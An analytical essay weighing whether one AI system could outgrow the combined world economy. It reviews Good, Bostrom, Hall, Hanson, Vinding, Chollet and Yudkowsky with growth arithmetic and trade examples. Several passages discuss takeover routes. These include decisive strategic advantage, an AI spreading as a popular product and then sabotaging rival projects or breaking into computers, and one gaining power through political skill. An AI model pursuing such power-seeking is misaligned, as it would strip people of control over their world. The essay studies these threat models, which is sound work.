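# Could one machine overtake humans and machines together?

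## What is being compared

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that a single AI system could one day become more capable than the rest of the world put together, meaning all people, firms and states, along with the machines and other AI systems they use. Other writers think that no one system could outgrow a world that keeps improving and has AI of its own. The disagreement matters because many accounts of AI catastrophe involve one system overpowering everyone, and a system that the others could jointly resist would struggle to do so.

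In this debate, a single machine means one AI system and all its copies, however many are running, as long as they pursue the same set of aims. A million copies that serve customers with conflicting aims do not count as one machine.

The best-known early statement of the idea used a much easier comparison, between a machine and any individual person. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. "Intelligence explosion" is still the name for rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI.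 Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition compares the machine with one man at a time, but his conclusion is about mankind, so it needs a further argument. A machine could outperform every living chip designer individually without outperforming the chip industry, which has thousands of designers, their software and their factories, and by then would probably also have AI systems only slightly worse than the new one.

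### One expert, one organisation, everyone else

Later writers set higher thresholds, though by different amounts. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described an intelligence explosion as leading to systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". That is a much higher threshold than surpassing any one person, but the word "biological" excludes the machines that humanity will always have when it faces an AI system.

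Three thresholds make the comparison clearer. The lowest is the level of one expert, which is roughly the threshold Good used. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start slightly lower in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where they use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are.

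Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with a large hypothetical organisation, in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The group is about the size of a whole research field or a big corporation, and its effort comes to some hundreds of thousands of years of expert work. The technology is held at 2010 because people perform better with better tools, so the human standard would otherwise keep changing. In the extreme, a group of people with no such limit could match any superintelligence by building one first and then handing it the problem.

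The highest threshold is the rest of the world, which has several billion people rather than tens of thousands, and whose technology isn't frozen at 2010 or any other date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom charted something like this threshold in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace explains that the curve of machine intelligence passes the level of one human, then the level at which a single AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and finally "strong superintelligence". Bostrom drew the line for civilisation flat, at its 2014 level. A realistic line would slope upwards, perhaps steeply if AI helps people do research.

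In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik illustrates the same mistake by comparing picturing human-level AI arriving in the present world to picturing a Tyrannosaurus in a human city. By the time such a system exists, narrower systems will have beaten people in many fields, one after another, and people will be using those systems, including to respond to whatever the new one does.

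Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test for superintelligence, which they call "human obsolescence". A system passes if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They set the test aside, partly because it may be much harder to pass and partly because people are needed to elicit the outputs that people find worthwhile. Passing it would not show that a system had overtaken the rest of the world. The system could gain nothing from human help and still be weaker than its rivals combined, if those rivals were other machines of similar quality.

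### Speed and concentration

"Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People use the word to describe both how fast AI grows and how much of the growth happens in one place. Bostrom classifies takeoffs only by duration. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Tomasik contrasts a "hard" takeoff, in which one computer or set of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own, with a "soft" one, in which AI transforms society as a whole in a more distributed and continuous way. Each of his terms combines speed with how concentrated the growth is. Tomasik recognizes this difficulty and suggests that duration may matter less than whether a few developers or society at large will control the outcome.

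Vinding writes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that "fast AI development does not imply concentrated AI development." All four combinations (fast or slow, concentrated or not) are at least conceivable.

- **Fast and concentrated:** one laboratory's system improves itself over a few weeks and leaves every competitor behind.
- **Fast and distributed:** something like an entire economy of machines grows quickly together, which is the picture Vinding offers, and no member of it gets far ahead.
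- **Slow and concentrated:** one country nationalises its AI research and, over thirty years, outcompetes everybody else.
- **Slow and distributed:** AI enters one industry after another, in many countries, over most of a century.

According to Vinding, the long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was mainly about how concentrated growth would be, though people usually remember it as being about speed. Vinding sides with Hanson, who expected distributed growth.

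The speed of growth still affects how concentrated capability is, because faster growth turns the same lead in time into a wider gap in capability. Suppose the second-best project is six months behind the best. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up. If it doubles every four months, the leader is about 2.8 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. This assumes the runner-up stays six months behind as growth speeds up, which is far from obvious. Even a machine 64 times as capable as its nearest rival would be less capable than a world with a hundred such rivals.

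Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) adopts this definition and makes it more exact by requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make.

The result might be a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, as could a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced.

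An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage and not use it. Tomasik points to the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. It is unclear whether that monopoly amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by striking early. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942.

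### How long overtaking would take

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the growth of everyone else. The numbers are an illustration and not a forecast.

Suppose that capability is a single quantity and that a machine starts with a share *s* of the world's total, which leaves 1 − *s* for the rest. The machine grows at rate *p* and the rest at rate *g*, both constant and both compounding continuously, so that a quantity which doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. After *t* years the ratio of the machine's capability to that of the rest is

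*s* / (1 − *s*) × e^((*p* − *g*)*t*)

and the machine draws level when the ratio reaches 1, which happens after

*t* = ln((1 − *s*) / *s*) / (*p* − *g*) years.

If a machine begins with 0.1% of world capability, the rest of the world has 999 times as much, so the machine has to double about ten times relative to the rest to catch up.

| Growth of the machine | Growth of the rest of the world | Years until the machine draws level |
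|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3% a year | 10.4 |
| Doubles every four months | 3% a year | 3.4 |
| Doubles every four months | Doubles every eight months | 6.6 |
| Any rate | The same rate | Never |

The difference between the two growth rates matters far more than the machine's starting share. If the machine doubles yearly and the rest grows 3% a year, cutting the starting share from 0.1% to 0.01% lengthens the wait only from 10.4 years to 13.9. But even a machine growing at an unprecedented rate would never catch up if the rest grew just as fast.

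In the case where both sides grow quickly, the machine would have to beat a world far more capable than today's. Doubling in capability every four months, it would match what the rest of the world can do today after about 3.3 years. It would need another 3.3 years to catch up with the rest of the world, which by then would be roughly a thousand times as capable as at the start.

Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year, which is plausible for one input to AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the computing power available for AI after accounting for better chips, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. But this estimate covers AI development generally, and much of that growth goes to a leading system's rivals, so it raises *g* as well as *p*. They also leave open whether capability grows as fast as effective compute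 or much more slowly.

Constant rates are a poor assumption over a decade. Self-improvement could raise *p* as the machine gets better at AI research, while harder problems or a shortage of chips could lower it. The two rates also depend on each other, since other firms can buy the machine's services or copy its methods. Grace similarly argues that until a system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

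Treating capability as one number is probably worse. The closest theoretical measure is the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues use it to formalize the idea of general intelligence, but do not apply it literally. They accept that real systems may be "jagged", much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Nobody has measured what share of world capability any AI system holds, and 0.1% is only a round number.

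Half of the total is not a natural threshold either. The discussion under *Superintelligence 7* considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this was too strict, because a machine might need to beat only a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or might steal wealth faster than the world economy creates it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI was better suited to production than to war, so a dominant firm would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to seize other people's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change, especially one that surprised most of the world, could produce a decisive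 strategic advantage.

Takahashi argues that a lead might have to be very large. Outwitting rivals requires predicting them, and the computation needed for many such problems rises steeply with their size, often exponentially. Extra computing power therefore adds only a little foresight, so a machine would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other agent to be safe from being outsmarted.

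### Four positions

Critics of the idea of a runaway machine, including J. Storrs Hall, say that such a machine would have to outpace the entire world economy, which is also improving and using AI. Tomasik finds Hall's argument one of the more convincing. Their opponents think a system able to improve itself could grow so much faster than everything around it that the size of the world economy would only delay the result. Others expect a company or a country, with its people and machines working together, to pull ahead of all the others. Machines as a group may also leave people behind without any single machine, company or country winning. Tomasik expects machines as a group to do so at some point, even in a soft takeoff.

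## The case that the economy outgrows any one part of it

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall made the economic argument against a runaway machine in a paper called "Engineering Utopia". It is listed among the papers for the 2008 workshop that followed AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Hall repeated the analysis a year later in a Foresight Institute essay, *Singularity, part 3*. He was arguing against the idea of a "seed AI", a program that rewrites itself so quickly that it goes from human level to far beyond it overnight.

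### Buying improvements instead of making them

Hall argues that an AI that wants to improve as fast as possible should specialise in what it is good at and buy the rest. It needs both better hardware and better software, so an AI that is good at software should sell software and buy chips, while one that is good at designing chips should do that full time and buy its software. An AI that made everything itself would spend much of its effort on things it does relatively badly, while specialists elsewhere kept getting better at them. Kaj Sotala's summary of "Engineering Utopia" in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* is that one AI may be developing better models of cognition to improve its own software, but the rest of the economy is developing better models too.

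Hall's essay roughly calculates how fast one AI could improve itself. He estimates that 1% of Americans are scientists or engineers and that 1% of those work in fields related to cognitive science, which makes 30,000 people whose work improves AI. He supposes that together they improve it at the pace of Moore's law, the exponential growth in what computer chips can do. Each person's share of that growth is then 0.002% a year. (His figures fit a combined growth rate of 60% a year, compounded continuously, which means a doubling about every fourteen months.) So an AI with the ability of one researcher would improve itself by about 0.002% a year if it did nothing else. If it had to earn money to support itself and could reinvest only 10% of its resources, as Hall assumes, it would improve by about 0.0002% a year.

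Such an AI would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. It would then improve as fast as the whole computer industry while contributing almost nothing to the industry's progress.

Hall thinks an AI should give up trading only when it can match the industry's rate of improvement on its own, which by his figures takes the equivalent of 30,000 full-time researchers. If that number stayed fixed, an AI growing at a rate of 0.6 a year would reach it in about seventeen years. But Hall calls the break-even point a "moving target". Once human-level AI costs less than a human worker, anyone can employ it, and the number of minds working on chips and cognitive science grows as fast as the AI does. Hall gives the example of Intel, which will keep getting better at making chips as the AI does, so the AI will always be better off buying from Intel. An AI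 that tried to improve in isolation would fall further and further behind the market.

Hall says this conclusion holds even if his estimates are far off. If the AI devoted all its resources to improving itself, and 300 researchers were enough to sustain Moore's law, the AI would still improve itself by only 0.2% a year.

The more important assumption is that the AI starts out equal to one person. Hall assumes this because he thinks many stories about an overnight takeoff are circular, since they give the machine superhuman abilities before it has begun to improve itself. He also thinks that large-scale programming draws on every mental ability, so a machine is unlikely to be vastly better at programming than at everything else. But a single machine includes all its copies, and a laboratory that can run one copy can often run many. Thirty thousand copies with the same aims would match Hall's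 whole research community on their first day. (Hall does consider 30,000 copies, but as a community of AIs, which he expects to grow enormously.) Whether the copies then pulled ahead would depend on whether other people could run similar ones.

Some of Hall's supporting evidence is also out of date. He thought that an AI with free use of a laboratory's computers could not get far because laboratories had so few of them, which was fair in 2009 but isn't now. He also argued that advances in programming quickly become tools for human programmers, and that if automatic programming were easy, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. AI coding assistants are now common, so he could no longer cite their absence as evidence that automatic programming is hard. But developers sell these assistants to anyone who will pay, much as he expected.

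Hall argues that a runaway machine would have to outpace the whole world economy. Tomasik adds a comparison with power-hungry people, who usually go to Wall Street, Silicon Valley or K Street, the centre of Washington lobbying, because plotting world domination in isolation works badly. He offers two possible reasons an AI might be different. It might devise a strategy that no human has thought of, though he doubts this, or it might copy itself across the internet.

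Tomasik takes the copying more seriously, but he points out that a good way for an AI to spread is to become a useful product that many people want to install, which is what Hall recommends. Once installed everywhere, the AI might sabotage rival projects or break into computers around the world. Tomasik finds this more plausible than a rapidly self-improving superintelligence, and he thinks even a human-level AI might manage it. On his reading, Hall's argument makes explosive growth in one machine unlikely, but it doesn't make a takeover unlikely.

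Bostrom expects interest in a promising project to increase the effort going into it, until the project drives most of its own improvement. *Superintelligence 6* includes the reply that more interest will bring more effort, but will still leave the project far too small to rival the world in producing the inputs it needs.

### Many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher for nine years, reaches a similar conclusion from the way innovation works. His November 2008 post "Fund UberTool?", which opens the collected debate between him and Yudkowsky, considers tools that people use to improve other tools. Better measuring instruments, for example, help engineers build better machine tools, which help them build better instruments. The post imagines a company, UberTool, that asks investors to fund such a loop and plans to keep the results private until it can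 take over most industries. Loops like this are common and usually run out of easy gains. Hanson counts no more than three in history that changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that rewrites its own mind is recursive in a much stronger sense than any set of tools, so he considers the historical record of such loops a poor guide.

In a later post, "I Still Don't Get Foom" ("foom" means a sudden explosion in one system's power), Hanson explains why he doubts that a single insight could put a project far ahead. Tomasik quotes him as saying that he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and that getting lots of details right mattered much more. A small team would also struggle to pull far ahead in learning as a whole, since that would take a large lead in hundreds of separate kinds of learning.

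Suppose a system's capability is its average performance on 200 equally important skills. A breakthrough that doubles its performance on one skill raises the average by half a per cent, while one that doubles its performance on every skill doubles the average. Hanson's argument therefore depends on breakthroughs that improve every skill at once being rare or small.

In Tomasik's experience, the data used to train a system matter more than the algorithm. He attributes much of Google's performance to having so many users that even obscure searches and spelling mistakes appear in its logs. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who argues that growing knowledge forces people to specialise, so a project that wants to lead in every area would have to hire specialists in every area and would no longer be a small group.

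Since Hanson wrote those posts, single language models have begun doing work that once required many separate programs, which suggests that the kinds of learning are less separate than he supposed. But training the best models takes data and computing power that a small project cannot afford, which supports his argument about size. That argument still holds against a lone genius with a clever program, though it is much weaker against a company that already employs thousands of people and can also run many copies of its own AI.

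### What past growth revolutions suggest

Hanson also argues from economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicts that machine intelligence could bring a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up nearly 280 times with farming and 60 times with industry. Another 60-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to three months, and a 280-fold one would cut it to about three weeks.

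Hanson restated his position in a 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. Hanson thinks a decade is plenty of time for the usual testing of large computer systems to reveal AI whose aims have gone wrong.

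Hanson contrasts this with a scenario in which one small venture stumbles on a single extremely potent innovation and quickly grows from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including all the other AIs. For that to happen, the venture would have to stop others from using its innovation during this growth. Its system would have to be far smarter in almost every important area and very good at managing the internal coordination problems of enormous size. It would also have to be an agent with its own plans, not just a tool. Hanson accepts that this is logically possible, but he sees no precedent for it, since large parts of the world took off together in the earlier revolutions.

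*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions forecasting from historical trends, because nobody can tell when a trend will stop without knowing its causes. To judge whether a 100-megaton nuclear bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, people would work out the effects of the blast and of losing the region's economy, rather than reason that extinction within minutes is unlikely because economic transitions have historically taken much longer. But if people must study the causes before they can tell which trends are relevant, the trends add little. On this view, a superintelligent system could build a highly productive economy from scratch, whatever the human economy was doing, so the history of competition between firms would not constrain it.

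Someone in the comments, evidently Hanson, replies that this gets the order of events wrong. A single dominant, extremely intelligent AI exists only after one AI has far outgrown all the others, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. He adds that his critics call his use of historical rates arbitrary but offer no other basis for estimating how fast things would go. One answer in the same discussion is that designs for powerful planning systems are probably simple, so the path to the first of them may be short. That is at least a claim about causes, though nobody there shows that it is true.

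The objection about causes seems right but limited. Three revolutions are too few to predict the date or speed of a fourth, and they don't by themselves show that growth will be shared. A better question is why growth was shared before.

Suppose a country with 1% of the world economy industrialises alone and doubles its output every 15 years, while output everywhere else continues to double every 900 years. The country would need about a century to overtake the rest of the world combined. Britain had roughly 1% of the world's people when its industry took off, but it was not the only industrial country for that long, because others industrialised within decades.

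Now suppose the same 1% enters Hanson's next era alone and doubles every three months, while everyone else doubles every 15 years. It overtakes the rest of the world in about twenty months. A venture that starts with 0.01% needs just under three and a half years. At these growth rates, an innovation that took decades to spread would spread too late, so Hanson's conclusion is more fragile than it looks. The problem remains despite his decade-long transition, because that is how long the world economy takes to change over, and one participant might still start well before the others within that decade.

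### A trade between unequal partners

Hall's advice to specialise is an application of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is worse at producing everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 units of software or 10 units of hardware in a year, or any mix of the two, while the rest of the world can make 1,000 units of either. The rest of the world is better at both, but it gives up only 1 unit of software for every unit of hardware it makes, while the AI gives up 10. Trading at any rate between 1 and 10 units of software per unit of hardware leaves both sides better off.

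Suppose one unit of hardware trades for 2 units of software, and each side would split its effort equally between the two goods without trade. Alone, the AI would have 50 units of software and 5 of hardware. If it makes only software and sells half, it still has 50 units of software but gets 25 of hardware, five times as much.

Now suppose the AI's output grows a hundredfold, to 10,000 units of software or 1,000 of hardware, while the rest of the world stays the same. The AI can now make ten times as much software as everyone else, or as much hardware as they can. It still gives up 10 units of software for each unit of hardware it makes, so it still gains by buying some hardware.

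| | Without trade | With trade at 2 software for 1 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the start | 50 software, 5 hardware | 50 software, 25 hardware |
| Rest of the world at the start | 500 software, 500 hardware | 525 software, 500 hardware |
| AI after growing a hundredfold | 5,000 software, 500 hardware | 5,000 software, 820 hardware |
| Rest of the world after the AI has grown | 500 software, 500 hardware | 800 software, 600 hardware |

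(In the later trade the AI makes 5,800 units of software and 420 of hardware, then swaps 800 units of software for 400 of hardware. The rest of the world makes only hardware.)

So Hall is right that trading beats isolation, and this can remain true after the AI becomes the larger producer. But trading doesn't prevent the AI from growing large. At the start, trade gives the AI five times as much hardware and gives the rest of the world only 5% more software. If the AI reinvests its gains, trade may be how it catches up. It may also gain influence that has little to do with output. In a comment on Sotala's post, Vadim Kosoy points out that power is distributed very unevenly among people, and that an AI with charisma and political skill could take part in human society and end up monopolising most of the power.

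Trade also matters less to the AI as it grows. If its output were 10,000 times the original, it could make 100,000 units of hardware by itself but buy at most 1,000 from the rest of the world. That gain might not be worth the trouble of dealing with slower partners. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. To that mind, a task would seem to take an hour if another digital mind did it and a month and a half if a human did. The AI might still have to order physical goods from people, but *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, an Alignment Forum article that cites Hall's paper, predicts that even this would end once the machines had learned to make what people make. They would then trade only among themselves.

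Continued trade also doesn't guarantee that people prosper. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines take over some jobs and make the jobs people still do more valuable. At first machines do only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise as machines improve. Eventually they do most jobs, and wages can fall even though people still sell their labour.

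### Shared progress

The critics' conclusion that no machine outgrows the rest of the world also requires progress to be shared. The improvements that make one machine better must reach everyone else quickly, or everyone else must make similar improvements independently. Otherwise, the machine can buy whatever the world sells and still grow faster than the rest of the world.

Hall defends this claim by pointing to the market for tools and labour. New programming techniques become products, and cheap AI workers are available to chipmakers and software firms as well as to the first AI, so his break-even point keeps moving. Hanson argues that a lead in hundreds of areas would require hundreds of advances, and one venture would have to keep enough of them from its competitors while it grew. A commenter on Sotala's post adds that a world full of competing AI projects will already have found the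 easy gains, leaving few for a newcomer that begins to improve itself.

Each of these defences assumes something about access. Cheap AI workers help Intel only if somebody will sell them to it. Easy gains disappear for everyone only if the rivals who find them publish them, or if the newcomer starts no better than they did. A seller can also provide a service without sharing the method behind it. The clients of Hall's AI accountant get their accounts done, but they don't learn how to build a better AI.

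The critics reply that a machine that hides its best work earns nothing from it, and Hall's whole case is that a machine without income falls behind. If it sells its best work, customers can use it in their own research, and competitors can study what it does. As a compromise, a developer could sell an older system and keep the newest for its own research, so that customers fund the growth of a system they cannot use. How much this helps depends on how far the private system is ahead of the one on sale and how long rivals take to catch up, both of which people can try to measure.

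## The case that intelligence belongs to societies

Hall and Hanson argue that a machine as clever as a person, or somewhat cleverer, would still be a small producer in a very large economy. Other critics think it is a mistake to compare the machine with a person, because most of what people call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools, language, written records and the division of labour. On this view, a machine could surpass every human brain and still not surpass human civilisation.

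The simplest version of the case comes from an article in The Conversation, which suggests comparing AI with the "Global Brain" rather than a single human brain. The Global Brain is Francis Heylighen's name for the shared intelligence of people connected by technology. AI will seem bound to overtake the human brain, which has hardly changed in about 100,000 years, but the Global Brain has no obvious limit, and AI is one of the tools that improve it.

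The article's predictions have held up less well. It cited the clumsy robots at the 2013 RoboCup tournament as evidence that machines would long need people to interpret the world for them, and it argued that there was no real economic incentive to build machines for tasks that people already do well. Companies now spend heavily on machines that write, draw and program. But those machines also add to the Global Brain, so their success doesn't justify comparing a machine with a single brain.

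### Companies that already improve themselves

Ramez Naam, a software engineer, argued in 2010 that greater-than-human intelligences already exist and already improve themselves. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*, quotes him at length. Hall saw Intel as the supplier an AI would buy its chips from, whereas Naam sees Intel itself as a superintelligence made of people and computers. Its engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips make those computers faster. The faster computers then run better simulations and take over more of the design work for the next chip.

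This loop has operated for decades without causing runaway growth. Naam points out that Google's revenue, workforce and stock of servers all grew more slowly in percentage terms as the company got larger, as did those of Intel and most large technology firms. He concludes that positive feedback is powerful, but that negative feedback usually appears too and slows growth.

Intel's loop improves only part of Intel, though. Faster chips speed up the design software, but the engineers think no faster. Suppose a chip takes 100 days to design, half of it computer time and half thinking, and each new generation of chips runs software twice as fast.

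| Chip generation | Days if only the computers speed up | Days if the designers speed up too | Days if both speed up but each chip is twice as hard to design as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 56.3 | 12.5 | 100 |

The time can never fall below 50 days with human designers, but with AI designers it could keep halving unless the problems get harder just as quickly. Intel's history shows that a feedback loop isn't enough for runaway growth, but it is weak evidence about a loop that also improves the designers. Part of the slowdown at large firms is also unrelated to design, since a company that already sells to most of its market cannot keep doubling its sales.

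In another post, which the writer Gwern quotes, Naam considers what happens when the designers do improve. He starts from computational chemistry, where the computing needed to model a molecule grows much faster than the molecule's size. Even the fastest, least accurate methods need four times the work for twice the size. If designing a mind twice as intelligent also takes four times the work, Naam reasons, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

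The 70% figure seems to be a mistake. The square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2, but using it this way assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can design only a mind of 1, when the team in Naam's example has just designed a mind of 2. An AI with twice the team's ability could, in the same time, design a mind of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. Its successors would reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series would level off at 4. Each AI would be more intelligent than its maker, but by a smaller margin each time. Naam is still right that this isn't a runaway, as long as the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence. If it rose only in proportion to intelligence, each AI would be twice as intelligent as the last. We can't tell from chemistry which assumption is closer to the truth.

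### Can the economy explode?

Vinding, who sided with Hanson on concentration, takes intelligence to mean the ability to achieve goals. He thinks people often adopt this definition but then talk about mental ability alone. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would be no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. They might improve these machines more quickly, but only up to physical limits. Vinding estimates that most engines and energy technologies already run at 15% to 40% of the maximum possible efficiency, which leaves room for one to three doublings.

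Vinding argues that software engineers may not be the main bottleneck in building better machines, and that even if they were, removing that bottleneck would soon expose others. A million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of chips and energy. Getting more of those means improving mines, factories and power grids, which is the work of the whole economy. He therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as the question of whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past. But computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable or declined slightly, which he takes as a reason to doubt that more machine thinking would produce an explosion.

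Much of human ability comes from culture, as a comparison between thirty people and thirty chimpanzees shows. With modern equipment and training, the people could do almost anything they liked to the chimpanzees. If they had never learned anything from anyone, not even a language, they might fare no better in a forest than the chimpanzees. But over many generations their descendants would probably develop language, tools and farming, and the chimpanzees' descendants would not. Culture explains most of the gap today, and a difference in brains explains why only the people can build up a culture. A better kind of mind might therefore have little advantage at first and a large one later, and a machine that learns fast could gain that large advantage quickly.

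Under Vinding's definition, the tools that a machine controls also count towards its intelligence, just as human tools count towards ours. A program that ran a chip factory would be more intelligent, in this sense, than the same program without one. It therefore matters who controls the tools. Vinding finds it extremely difficult to imagine any single agent taking control of the world's infrastructure, because so many people run it together. Explosive economic growth would not by itself determine who has control, since ownership could stay as divided as it is now or one owner could end up with most of the growth.

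Kevin Kelly makes a related argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because much of it is contradictory and the missing data can come only from new experiments. Kelly also denies that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects minds to follow the same pattern, with specialists always beating a "do everything" mind at their own tasks.

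Experiments do take time, and greater intelligence might reduce how many are needed but can't eliminate them. Kelly's point about specialists is a weaker objection, because thousands of specialised programs with the same aims would still count as a single machine.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes long passages of the essay. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found.)

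Chollet argues that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. He writes that children who grow up outside human society cannot acquire language later. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Even today, people with exceptional IQs rarely gain exceptional power. He concludes that improving a brain on its own would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt achieves little if nothing else changes.

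Chollet argues that the self-improving system is civilisation. In his view, any superhuman AI will have been built by billions of people over thousands of years, using books, mathematics and computers. Like a person, the AI will be unable to design anything greater than itself on its own, but it will be able to contribute to a civilisation that can. Whenever one part of the system speeds up, other parts become bottlenecks, and smarter parts are harder to coordinate. Chollet thinks this is why science advances at a roughly constant pace, with about as much progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

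Chollet accuses believers in an intelligence explosion of thinking only about individual agents. Yudkowsky's most important reply is that if a computing system seems from the outside to pursue goals coherently, the practical consequences are the same whether it is "a hundred agents or a single agency".

This seems right, so the social nature of intelligence doesn't by itself rule out a runaway machine, since the machine could itself be a society of agents. But the reply applies only to a system that acts as one. A hundred agents working for competing firms don't, and Chollet expects AI to spread through civilisation in roughly that way. Yudkowsky replies that Chollet expects this because he assumes an AI can improve AI only a little, which his earlier arguments haven't established.

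They also disagree about whether general intelligence exists at all. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that nobody has to solve all possible problems, because the real world has patterns. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next toss of a coin whose bias is unknown. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is

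(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

The rule gives heads a probability of 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It starts without information about the coin's bias, but its predictions soon become almost as good as those of someone who knew the bias all along. It is more general than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73%, and a person who can also spot sequences such as heads, tails, tails is more general still. Yudkowsky sees no reason why something could not be more general than a person.

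His main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go from scratch by playing against itself. In three days, it surpassed what people had learned about the game over its whole history. No human could have done that alone, so the limits of individual humans are a poor guide to the limits of machines.

Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess in less than a day, but Vinding objects that this day of practice drew on decades of hardware development and years of work on the algorithm. The result was also not overwhelming. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. These programs still depended on human knowledge of computing, even though they didn't need human knowledge of the games. Go is also unusually easy for a computer to learn alone, because it can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of games quickly. Nobody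 can simulate a living cell that well, and Kelly's point about experiments matters most in cases like this.

Yudkowsky also describes a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, probably because speech connects them so slowly, and that a machine would not need a thousand times the power of one brain to beat a thousand people. It was only one game, but it suggests that a crowd is weaker than its number of brains would imply. The match doesn't show how Kasparov would have done against a crowd with a good chess computer, which is closer to what a runaway machine would face.

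Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who use ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that progress might then be only 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous change. If the work consists of thinking, which speeds up 1,000 times, and waiting, which doesn't speed up, his guess implies that waiting takes up less than 2% of the time at the start. If it takes up 20%, even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only five times faster. Researchers could choose smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expects, which would probably reduce the waiting somewhat.

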